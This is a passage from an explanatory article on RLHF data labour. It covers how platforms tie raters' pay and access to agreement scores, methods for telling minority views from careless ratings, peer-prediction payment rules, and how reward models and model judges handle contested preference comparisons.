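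A real pool also contains careless raters, and the cutoff improves the labels only if enough of the people it removes are careless. In OpenAI's later summarisation project, leaving out data from low-agreement workers did not help.

### Where platforms documented the link

The most direct published link between agreement and pay is in Amazon Mechanical Turk's *HIT Review Policies*, a page of instructions for requesters. The page describes a setting that automatically approved or rejected work according to a "Worker Agreement Score", the percentage of questions on which a worker gave the agreed answer.

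In Amazon's example, three workers answer four questions, apparently about a piece of clothing. Two call it a coat and one calls it a sweater. Two say it is blue and one says green, and all three say it is large. No two answers to the fourth question match, so that question doesn't count. The first worker scores 100 percent, and the other two score 66 percent because each disagreed with the majority once. If the requester had set the rejection threshold at 70 percent, those two workers would have earned nothing.

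A rejection also affected later work. It left the worker unpaid and lowered the worker's approval rating, as Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig explain in a post for the research company CloudResearch. Requesters in Rothschild and colleagues' study set minimum ratings of 95, 98 or 99 percent. A worker with 98 approvals out of 100 would have been ineligible for tasks that required 99 percent.

Requesters could base pay on gold questions instead of agreement. In an example from Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Review Policy Use Cases*, workers screen 20 photos for inappropriate content, and the requester automatically approves anyone who gets at least four of five gold questions right. Agreement among three workers decides which labels to accept for the other 15 photos, but it doesn't affect who gets paid. Amazon Mechanical Turk closed on September 30, 2026.

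Toloka's guides, last updated in 2023, describe a similar system. A requester can calculate how often each worker matches the majority and use the result to set a skill score or block the worker. One sample rule bans workers from a project if they have given at least three answers and fewer than 65 percent of them match the majority. *How to check Tolokers* also suggests using the percentage to "reward" workers, and advises paying highly skilled workers more.

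However, Toloka tells requesters not to use the majority rule for tasks without a correct answer, and gives the example "Which image do you like best?" Preference comparisons often have no correct answer either.

The mix of easy and contested comparisons above shows why the advice is sensible. With five raters per comparison, a careful rater who sides with the majority would match the winning answer 95 percent of the time, while a careful dissenter would match it 72 percent of the time. The gap is wider than it was with a random peer because a vote exaggerates the majority's lead. Toloka's sample rule considers at most ten answers. Over that many, the majority rater has about a 0.1 percent chance of scoring below 65 percent, and the dissenter has a 29 percent chance.

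These guides show that requesters could make pay or access to work depend on agreement, but not how many did. In RLHF projects, the documented link is between agreement and access. OpenAI screened InstructGPT candidates partly on agreement, and Scale AI removed the work of low-agreement raters from HelpSteer2. An effect on pay is a fairly safe inference, since a rater who gets no tasks earns nothing.

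### Hourly pay and pay per accepted task

A rater paid by the hour loses no money immediately when a reviewer rejects a label, although repeated rejections may keep her off the next project. A rater paid only for accepted tasks loses the payment for each task a reviewer rejects. If a 15-minute task pays $4 and reviewers reject one in five, she earns $12.80 an hour instead of $16.

A job advertisement may not make clear which system applies. TELUS Digital's *Content Reviewer* listing, for people who rate search results, estimates earnings of $14 an hour, but pay is based on completed tasks and may vary with quality and productivity. The listing doesn't define quality, so any link between pay and agreement is an inference.

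In the Communications Workers of America report, a Telus worker explains that a rater who spends ten minutes on a task allotted five is paid for only five, which cuts a $14 hourly rate to $7 for that task. The rater therefore has little reason to study a close comparison when the obvious choice is also the most likely to match other raters' answers.

Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, can pay nothing for a task that runs over its time limit. A former worker told the Communications Workers of America that tasks on some projects expired after an hour, and that the worker then lost both the task and the pay. Another assignment gave workers two hours to make a model fail and paid nothing if they couldn't.

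circe, in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by a pseudonymous writer who trains language models, describes a friend's experience of writing mathematics problems for Outlier. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve each problem. Outlier advertised $50 an hour, but about half of the assigned tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. If both kinds took equal time, the average would be $37.50. The friend also earned nothing for a problem that the model solved quickly. These tasks had definite answers, unlike most preference comparisons, but they show how far an advertised hourly rate can be from the pay a worker receives.

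Raters also put in unpaid time when they have to change projects. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Outlier workers in five countries said their training and meetings were mostly unpaid. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 53 percent of respondents said they weren't paid for qualification tests. A rater who loses access over a low quality score may therefore have to work for free before earning again, so giving an unusual label risks more than the pay for that task.

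### Quality scores and unexplained removals

The union conducted the same survey with the advocacy group TechEquity and held longer interviews with 15 of the 160 respondents. The survey asked whether employers clearly stated the metrics for remaining in good standing. Fourteen percent of respondents said the metrics were completely clear, 50 percent found them somewhat unclear, and 36 percent found them very unclear. Thirty-one percent had been suspended, and 88 percent of those received no pay during the suspension.

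The survey recruited people through social media and worker networks between April and July 2025, so workers with complaints may be overrepresented. Its respondents also include search raters, writers and others who may never compare two chatbot responses. The results are good evidence that many data workers don't know how companies judge them, but they don't establish that the hidden metric is agreement.

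In the interviews, a Telus worker said their employer gave out weekly ratings based on quality-control tasks. A GlobalLogic worker said they had to reach 97 percent accuracy, although the guidelines didn't cover many of the responses that came up. The report doesn't explain how GlobalLogic calculated accuracy. If accuracy meant agreement with a reviewer, a rater facing the mix of easy and contested comparisons above could reach 97 percent only by siding with the reviewer on every contested one. A rater who always took the other side on those comparisons would score 57 percent.

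A former Outlier worker described projects that "were subjective but they like to say it is objective". A reviewer without the worker's business expertise marked the work down. Managers often discouraged appeals because of the labor involved and told workers to raise their average by submitting more good tasks. Even if the company calls such a mark a quality score, it measures agreement with one reviewer, who may know less about the subject than the rater.

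The risk of such mismatches may have grown at Google. According to the report, Google's raters could previously skip responses they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 the company began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. If a specialist and a non-specialist then disagree, an agreement score won't show which of them misunderstood the response.

Accounts of removal are even harder to interpret. The friend in circe's essay lost access to Outlier and received a notice that gave no details of the alleged violation. Another Outlier worker told the Communications Workers of America about being suspended without pay for three months. The suspension ended when a manager intervened, so the worker suspected an automated flag. In Glassdoor's *Deactivated without warning after being invited to a better project* (2026), an anonymous reviewer reports being permanently deactivated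 after receiving a perfect quality rating. That notice listed four alleged violations, including copying or "mimicking" responses. None of these accounts shows that low agreement was the cause, and the last one suggests that a high score offers limited protection.

Platforms have a reason to be secretive about why they block workers, since a spammer who knew the exact cutoff could do just enough honest work to stay above it. Krista Pawloski, a Mechanical Turk worker, told the union that the platform justified its silence about suspensions as a way to prevent scams. Toloka shows only the requester why one of its quality rules blocked a worker, and directs banned workers to its support team for a manual review. But a careful rater who doesn't know the cutoff, or even what is being measured, may decide that the safest label is the one everyone else is likely to give.

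European law may soon require more openness. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* reports that EU countries have until December 2026 to write national rules under the Platform Work Directive, which covers algorithmic management as well as employment status.

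## Telling a minority view from a careless rating

In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank assumes that people usually give their best judgment. The case for filtering begins with this assumption, because a buyer can't check it and paid raters sometimes don't meet it. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and what the rater really thinks, and lists inattention, fatigue and ambiguous instructions among its causes. A buyer who keeps every label pays for these errors too.

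Random clicks cost the buyer more than their share of the labels suggests. Suppose 60 percent of careful raters prefer response A, a lead of 20 points. If a fifth of all labels are random clicks, the lead shrinks to 16 points. The buyer then needs about $1/0.8^2 = 1.56$ times as many labels to detect it as reliably, which raises the cost by about 56 percent.

### Raters who contradict themselves

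A rater who disagrees with other people may hold a minority view, but one who contradicts herself gives the buyer more reason to doubt her ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such contradictions in two public datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to language models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

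Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of their similar-prompt pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7 percent. If these figures measure unreliability, the typical rater is unreliable, and removing a few bad workers won't fix the data.

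However, similar prompts don't always call for similar scores. The PRISM median is hard to reconcile with the study's main count, in which 136 of 683 pairs, or 19.9 percent, were inconsistent. In a robustness check on a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9 percent were inconsistent, so the median apparently comes from that pool. Most of those pairs are probably different answers to the same prompt. PRISM sent each opening prompt to as many as four models, and four responses make six pairs, so its 8,011 conversations could produce about 48,000 pairs. A rater who correctly gave a good answer 80 and a bad one 40 would count as inconsistent.

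The 136 pairs are better evidence, but only 65 had the same response, and only 44 of those came from the same model. In one case, a rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases, all of which involved generic exchanges or factual questions. They classified another 14 as preferences the rater formed on the spot. One rater, for example, gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. These are real contradictions, though a rater may have scored a greeting relative to the other replies on the screen. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how often raters contradict themselves.

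The 36.7 percent figure for PluriHarms rests on seven pairs of prompts, and by Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, four of those pairs deserved different scores. In one pair, the first prompt asks how to gain the trust of children under 12 online, and the second asks the same about teenagers aged 14 to 16. Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find the first more harmful, yet someone who scored it 20 points higher still counts toward the 36.7 percent. Li and colleagues had deliberately generated prompts on the same subject at different levels of harm, so similar wording doesn't reliably indicate equal harm.

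On the three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, raters' two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7 percent of the time. These gaps may overstate how careless the raters were, because many may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't. In one pair, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the prompts had average scores of 79.6 and 64.7.

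The study also reports that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The underlying simulation drew five raters for each of 150 prompts. Using only the more consistent half of raters changed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. Together these make 28 of 150, almost exactly the reported share, so filtering out the inconsistent raters alone seems to change about 11 percent.

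That filter might also remove a point of view. It measures how much a rater's scores vary within a topic, relative to the same rater's scores for randomly chosen prompts. Someone who considers every prompt about self-harm dangerous will therefore look more consistent than someone who separates requests for safety advice from requests for methods. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the remaining ratings stricter, but not necessarily more careful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

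In other studies, raters were consistent with themselves but disagreed with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a delay, in reverse order, no score changed by more than one point. Agreement between raters was only 0.33 to 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people scored images again after five months. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.788 with their old ones, higher than the correlation between different people. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributed more of the disagreement in one labeling project to raters' stable tendencies than to random noise. None of these studies examined a commercial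 preference project, so a buyer can't use them to determine how much noise a vendor's labels contain.

### What a 2 to 1 split can show

A buyer with three raters per item often has to interpret a single dissenting label. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied such splits in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labeled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. These raters classified posts rather than choosing between two chatbot responses, and the study didn't test RLHF.

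Raters disagreed on 950 of the 1,892 posts in the test set. On 405 of those (42.6 percent), nobody chose "normal," and the raters split between hate speech and merely offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues interpret this concentration as a sign that people draw the line in different places. That is plausible, but hurried raters would also be more likely to confuse neighboring categories than distant ones.

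Three labels can't settle the matter. Suppose that on borderline posts 15 percent of raters have a higher threshold for hate speech, and that nobody makes mistakes. Three raters will split 2 to 1 on

$$3 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.38$$

or 38 percent of these posts. If everyone has the same threshold but misreads 15 percent of the posts, the share is also 38 percent. A majority vote usually corrects an error in the second case, but in the first it discards an opinion.

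HateXplain's raters highlighted the words that justified their labels. When two raters split between hate speech and offensive, at least 30 percent of the words highlighted by either were highlighted by both in 73.1 percent of cases. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This is good evidence that most dissenters read the post, but weaker evidence that they understood it, because a rater who misses the irony in a post may highlight the same slur as one who recognizes it. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that a 2 to 1 split could come from one rater's misreading.

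They also trained three classifiers on the data. The one trained on majority labels was right on 80 percent of the unanimous posts but only 58 percent of the disputed ones. A model with a separate output for each of 106 raters did slightly worse on disputed posts, at 54.5 percent, although it was less confident in its errors at the boundary. The test puts this model at a disadvantage because it treats the majority's label as the right answer, and because the researchers averaged the 106 outputs before scoring them, which can hide a minority's view.

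### Asking the same rater twice

A developer can check a rater's care without measuring her against other raters by repeating a comparison she has already judged. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The overhead is much larger on a short project. HelpSteer3-Preference kept an average of 19 judgments per rater, so 15 repeats would nearly double the work.

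Showing raters some comparisons twice can catch those who click at random. Someone who clicks at random on a two-way choice repeats the earlier answer half the time, and has only a 2 percent chance of matching on at least 15 of 20 repeats. A rater who repeats 95 percent of her answers will almost always reach 15. But an honest rater who leans only slightly towards one response, choosing it seven times out of ten, has a 9 percent chance of reaching 15. A developer can protect such raters by repeating only comparisons on which the rater expressed a strong preference.

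*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that repeating items can also make raters tired and careless. It proposes checking instead whether a rater's choices are consistent with each other. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and random clicks violate this rule a quarter of the time. The check needs three responses to the same prompt, but each comparison gives the developer a new, usable label.

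A rater can easily pass both checks by following a fixed rule. One who always picks the longer response will be perfectly consistent, and one who asks a chatbot every time will be fairly consistent. Reversing the order of the responses at least exposes someone who always picks the first. Ghafouri and colleagues add that consistency can't reveal a misunderstanding of the developer's question, since a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will still repeat her answers reliably.

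### Gold questions, timing and attention

Gold questions are fairer when a fact settles the answer, and agreement among earlier raters isn't a good substitute. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) describes a project in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers planned to use 12 items as a quality check because earlier raters had agreed on them unanimously. The new raters disagreed about those items too, so anyone who "failed" one might have read it in a different but reasonable way.

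Better gold questions might compare a correct sum with a wrong one, or a normal answer with one that just repeats the user's prompt. The second kind would have caught a PRISM rater who scored a repeated prompt 91 once and 50 another time. If each question takes 15 minutes at $16 an hour, 20 of them cost $80 in pay per rater, not counting the work of writing them.

Test questions with known answers catch raters who never read the responses, but they are less effective against raters who click at random only some of the time. If each question has two options and the pass mark is 16 out of 20, someone who clicks at random on half of all items and gets the rest right has a 41 percent chance of passing. Raters can also learn to recognise the questions or share the answers, so the developer has to keep writing new ones. A rater may also answer arithmetic test questions carefully but rush judgments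 about tone.

Timing checks cost almost nothing because rating software can record when a rater opens and submits each task. Reading two 300-word responses at 250 words a minute takes more than two minutes, so a ten-second answer is worth reviewing. A rater can defeat this check by waiting before submitting. An attention check, such as an instruction in the text to choose the second response, takes seconds to answer and exposes a rater who isn't reading. It is unlikely to catch one who skims for such instructions or uses a chatbot to read the text.

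Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option, so that raters without a preference don't have to invent one. The option is easy to add, but a lazy rater could use it to skip difficult comparisons. A developer would need to track how often each rater chooses it without penalising honest uncertainty.

### Written reasons

A written reason can show whether a dissenter noticed something or missed it. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tested this on 500 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels, then judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. Fewer items kept more than one label after annotators reviewed their own explanations, and fewer still after their peers did. The annotators themselves therefore later judged some of the apparent variation to be error, which is among the best evidence for cleaning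 data.

A developer can safely treat a label as a mistake if the rater withdraws it herself. But if her peers reject it, they may have found an error or may just not share her view, so relying on peer review can let the majority overrule minority views again.

Raters' reasons can also reveal disagreement that a count of their labels would miss. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), people gave the same label for different reasons on about 13 percent of items.

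Asking raters to explain their labels is an expensive check. If choosing takes three minutes and writing a reason takes two more, the price of a label rises by two-thirds before anyone reads the explanation. Having all four VariErr annotators judge every explanation would take 7,732 further judgments. A careless rater can still have a chatbot write a plausible reason. Asking for reasons on a small random sample, and letting the rater revise her own label, would keep most of the benefit at a lower cost.

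### Agreement within like-minded groups

A careful rater who often disagrees with the whole pool may agree with people who share her tastes. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model based on this idea. The model assumes that each group has its own correct label for each item, and that a rater either gives her group's label or answers out of a habit unrelated to the item. It uses the raters' answers to estimate both the groups' views and how often each rater is careful.

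NUTMEG was tested on simulated data with 150 raters, about 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority. Its estimates of each rater's competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an established model that assumes one correct label for everyone. The gain is large, but the simulated raters followed NUTMEG's own assumption that everyone in a group agrees.

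The model was less accurate about the minority's views because it had less data on them. Each item had five raters, and if a fifth of the pool belongs to the minority, 74 percent of items will have at most one minority rater. A developer can't measure agreement among minority raters on those items. To do so, the developer would have to recruit more minority raters or assign them to the same items.

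NUTMEG also needs groups of like-minded raters, and demographic categories don't identify them well. In PluriHarms, raters' demographic and psychological traits on their own explained only 2.3 percent of the variation in harm scores, although most of the variation came from the prompts, which limited how much traits could explain. *Who and What?* (2026) likewise found that individual differences may matter more than group characteristics on some items. NUTMEG can instead use groups based on raters' past behavior, but this requires a long record for each rater. It also creates a new way to cheat, because raters who always pick the longer response would look like a community with a shared taste.

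### Paying for honest minority answers

The checks above are meant to detect careless work, but a developer could also change what raters earn for dissenting. Like a matching bonus, peer prediction compares raters' answers, but it pays for the information in an answer instead of for the match.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains the original 2005 scheme by Miller and colleagues, in which the buyer uses a rater's answer to forecast what a randomly chosen peer will say, then pays the rater according to the forecast's accuracy. Suppose everyone believes the share of people who prefer response B is equally likely to be 30 percent or 10 percent. A rater who prefers B treats her own taste as evidence and raises the odds of the larger share to 3 to 1, so she expects 25 percent of her peers to choose B. A rater who prefers A expects about 19 percent. If the rater who prefers B reports B, the buyer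 forecasts 25 percent, which matches her own estimate. If she reported A, the buyer would forecast about 19 percent, which she believes is less accurate. She therefore expects to earn more by answering honestly, even though she expects most people to disagree with her.

The buyer has to know the raters' shared starting beliefs to make these forecasts. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum removes that requirement by asking each rater for her own choice and her estimate of how others will choose. An answer earns more if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than raters predicted:

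$$\text{score} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

The average is a geometric mean, and a separate payment rewards accurate predictions. With the beliefs above, the average prediction for B is about 20 percent if the larger minority exists and 19 percent if the smaller one does. In a large crowd of honest raters, the scores are:

| Answer | If 30 percent prefer B | If 10 percent prefer B |
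|---|---|---|
| A | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| B | +0.38 | −0.66 |

A rater who prefers B considers the first column three times as likely as the second. She expects to score 0.12 if she answers B and −0.07 if she answers A. A rater who prefers A gives the first column a 44 percent chance and expects to score 0.01 for A and −0.20 for B, so both raters expect a higher score if they answer truthfully.

This result depends on raters sharing the same starting beliefs, treating their own tastes as evidence about others, expecting everyone else to be honest, and caring only about their pay. It may not hold once real raters gain experience. If they learned that B is usually more common than predicted, those who prefer A could also earn more by answering B.

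The serum also needs many raters on each comparison, so it is a poor fit for projects that buy only one to three labels for each. *Theorist Toolbox* cites later versions for small groups, but warns that if all raters give uninformative answers, peer prediction can pay them at least as well as if they had all answered honestly.

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a simpler payment rule for pairwise comparisons and lists RLHF as a use. Each rater judges only one pair and makes no prediction. Suppose a rater compares a short response with a long one, while one peer compares a medium response with the short one and another compares it with the long one. If the rater picks the short response, the rule pays her when the medium response beats the long one and charges her when it beats the short one. If the short response is better than the long one, the medium response should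 beat the long one more often than it beats the short one.

The design may require up to six times as many comparisons as the developer planned, though the developer can use them as labels. A more serious limit is that it assumes raters are alike before they see the responses. If 70 percent of people prefer shorter responses and 30 percent prefer longer ones, a rater in the minority loses 0.8 points on average by picking the long response and would gain 0.8 by pretending to prefer the short one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may fail when preferences are polarized, which is when a developer most needs honest dissent.

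They tested the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75 percent of people would have earned a positive payment with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Nobody ranked sushi under these payments, so this was not a field test. The researchers chose 249 women of similar age and background who had spent more than five minutes on the task, to fit the rule's assumptions better. They report that the rule remained robust when they relaxed these criteria.

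Vendors have practical reasons to prefer hourly pay or simple agreement scores. A rater would struggle to predict her earnings under either peer-prediction rule, and a dispute over pay could depend on other people's answers to questions she never saw. Using peer prediction to evaluate models avoids this problem, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to language models' answers. A vendor that used it to pay people would reward some of them for disagreeing, while its clients might still treat agreement as a sign of quality.

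## Whether kept disagreement improves reward models and benchmark scores

Even if a vendor delivered every honest minority answer, the developer would still need a use for it. The reward model gives each response one score, and developers usually train one model for everyone, so rater-level labels are worth paying for only if they improve something the training team is judged on. They seldom raise scores on the usual tests, which typically count one response as correct.

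### What a test with one right answer rewards

RewardBench gives a reward model a point if it scores the response labeled better above the one labeled worse. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer response A, and the test labels A as better. A reward model that predicts 70 percent of people will choose A gets the same point as one that predicts 99 percent, although only the first prediction is accurate.

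A test could score the probabilities instead. Log loss, a standard measure, is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the recorded answer, so lower is better.

| How the test scores this comparison | Model predicts 70% | Model predicts 99% |
|---|---|---|
| One point for choosing A | 1 | 1 |
| Log loss against the majority label | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Average log loss against individual labels | 0.61 | 1.39 |

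If the majority label is the answer key, log loss makes the overconfident model look much better than the accurate one, which scores better only against the individual labels. A team could therefore build a better model of people's preferences and see its score stay the same or get worse.

Individual labels also limit accuracy. A model that picks one winner can match at most 70 percent of raters on this comparison. To do better, it would have to predict each person's choice, which helps in a product only if the company knows something about the user's tastes.

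### Contested comparisons in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

The 2024 study *Diverging Preferences* examined what individual labels could add, using two datasets that had been public only in aggregated form. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four raters. Raters could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response separately, so the researchers inferred each rater's preference from the difference between the two scores.

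Raters disagreed on 39 percent of MultiPref's comparisons and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's, counting only cases where at least one rater had more than a slight preference. On 11 percent of MultiPref's comparisons and 15 percent of HelpSteer2's, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

The researchers then sorted a sample of these disagreements into ten causes. The table shows six of them. A disagreement could have several causes, so the full columns add up to more than 100 percent.

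| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request that allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the response | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace would be a better gift. The two responses were 356 and 53 words long. In a HelpSteer2 example, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt, and the user could have meant either.

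The other four causes involve refusals. In MultiPref, 20 percent of the disagreements were between two responses that both refused, for example because one was more judgmental. HelpSteer2 had none of these, so the mix of causes depends heavily on the prompts.

These shares are rough estimates. Three of the researchers checked the categories by classifying 50 new comparisons from each dataset, and they agreed moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6. In a sample of 50, a share of 38 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points. Some disagreements labeled as errors may also be about values, since two people can notice the same mistake and differ over how much it matters. Still, length and format come up so often that carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

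### How ordinary reward models score contested comparisons

The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3 8B, a fairly small Meta model, and tested them on 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset. A useful reward model would give the two responses similar scores when people are divided and very different scores when people agree on which is better.

The standard models didn't do this. One of them learned to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated helpfulness scores directly. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. The gap was 1.22 when raters diverged, and 1.34 when some significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. The model's scores were therefore almost as far apart for the most divisive comparisons as for the clearest ones.

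Keeping every label made the reward model less confident overall but no better at identifying contested comparisons. When the researchers trained a Bradley-Terry model on all of MultiPref's labels instead of the majority's, the probability it gave to its chosen response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 where raters agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 where they saw a tie.

This result is discouraging for a team that has just paid for four raters. The team can easily add the extra labels to its existing training code, but the code still fits one score to each response.

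### Predicting a spread of scores

The alternative in *Diverging Preferences* is a reward model that predicts a range of opinion. For each response, it outputs a mean score $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which describes how much raters differ. The difference between the scores of A and B then follows a bell curve:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

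The correlation $\rho$ accounts for raters who judge two similar responses alike. During training, the researchers set $\rho$ based on the share of raters who called a tie.

Fixed cutoffs divide the curve into labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction means a slight preference, and anything larger means a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted share for each label is close to the share of raters who gave it.

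Suppose the two means are equal. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 68 percent of raters will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If it is 2, the model predicts 20 percent ties, with 23 percent of raters significantly preferring A and another 23 percent B. An ordinary reward model would give A and B equal scores in both cases.

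The study measured accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is how often the model's higher-scoring response matches an individual rater's choice. AUROC measures how well the model detects strongly contested comparisons. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen contested comparison as more contested than a randomly chosen one on which raters agreed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
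|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model was much better at finding contested comparisons than the model trained on majority labels, but only 0.1 points more accurate, so a team judged on accuracy would see almost no benefit. The model that predicted the probability of each score was the best at finding contested comparisons, but it was 2.4 points less accurate than the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels.

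Even the improved detection is too weak for many uses. If the scores for contested and agreed comparisons follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.615 means that a threshold that catches a third of contested comparisons also flags a fifth of the others. In a batch of 1,000 comparisons with 110 contested ones, MultiPref's share, it would flag about 37 contested comparisons and 178 others, so more than four in five flags would be wrong.

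The training method also matters. An earlier method for training the same kind of model reached an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref, but its accuracy was only 53.3 percent, barely better than chance. A team that tried this method first might reasonably have given up on the idea.

The study leaves out two experiments that a budget holder would want. It doesn't compare four labels on each of 10,000 comparisons with one label on each of 40,000, which would cost about the same. It also evaluates only reward models. The researchers suggest that a developer could remove contested comparisons or handle them separately during RLHF, but they did not train a language model this way to see how its responses would change.

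Researchers have since gained access to the individual judgments in HelpSteer3-Preference, and *PEBS* is one attempt to use rater-level information in training. Other recent work has focused on evaluation, where a few extra labels can affect many later decisions.

### Model judges and contested prompts

Developers also use language models as judges to evaluate other models. *Diverging Preferences* tested a widely used judging prompt on the same two datasets. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.1 percent of cases where raters agreed on one and in 73.8 percent of cases where they diverged. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when raters diverged (57.3 percent) than when they agreed on one (64.6 percent). But when some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, it picked a winner 65 percent of the time.

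The judge also favored certain kinds of response on contested prompts. When raters were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying one 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. When both responses refused, it favored those that suggested professional help and marked down plain refusals. On unclear requests, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while clarifying questions averaged 6.94.

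These preferences can influence which models developers build. A company might reasonably decide that its model should ask for clarification when a request is unclear, and some users would prefer that, but the model would score lower on a benchmark with this kind of judge.

The researchers looked for such cases in WildBench, a benchmark that uses real users' prompts and a model judge. They ranked its prompts with their HelpSteer2 model and read the 50 it predicted would be most divisive. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. In six others, a model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred another response in five of them. The second result is suggestive at best because it comes from only six prompts.

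The proposed remedy is to remove divisive prompts from tests of general ability. Benchmarks would then no longer penalize a reasonable policy, and their maintainers would have a practical use for rater-level labels. But this would also remove the prompts on which a model that handled disagreement well could show an advantage, so teams would have even less reason to train for that ability.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

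To check a model judge before relying on it, developers usually collect several human ratings for each item, reduce them to one label treated as correct and choose the judge that matches these labels most often. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show that this method can select the wrong judge when raters consider more than one rating reasonable but have to pick one.

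Suppose a company wants to block any response that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. It asks 100 raters to choose between "toxic" and "not toxic". Thirty choose "toxic", and another 30 choose "not toxic" but would have accepted either label. Since 60 raters consider "toxic" reasonable, the company would want to block the response. But the majority label is "not toxic", so a judge that labels the response toxic loses a point, and the company may choose a judge that lets it through.

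If all 70 people who chose "not toxic" had firmly rejected the other label, the ratings would be identical, but under the rule the company would allow the response. Analyzing the same ratings more carefully can't distinguish the two cases. To do that, the company has to let raters mark every label they find reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call these labels a response set.

They tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31 percent worse than those chosen with response sets. This is among the best evidence that richer labels could serve a developer's own interests. The company in the example would have reason to use them even if it didn't care about minority views, as long as it wanted a judge that applies its own rule correctly.

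The 31 percent figure is the worst case. The tasks covered qualities such as toxicity, factual consistency and relevance, not choices between two chatbot responses. The human ratings were also forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people who chose one label would have accepted another. The loss in a real project would depend on how often its raters found more than one label acceptable.

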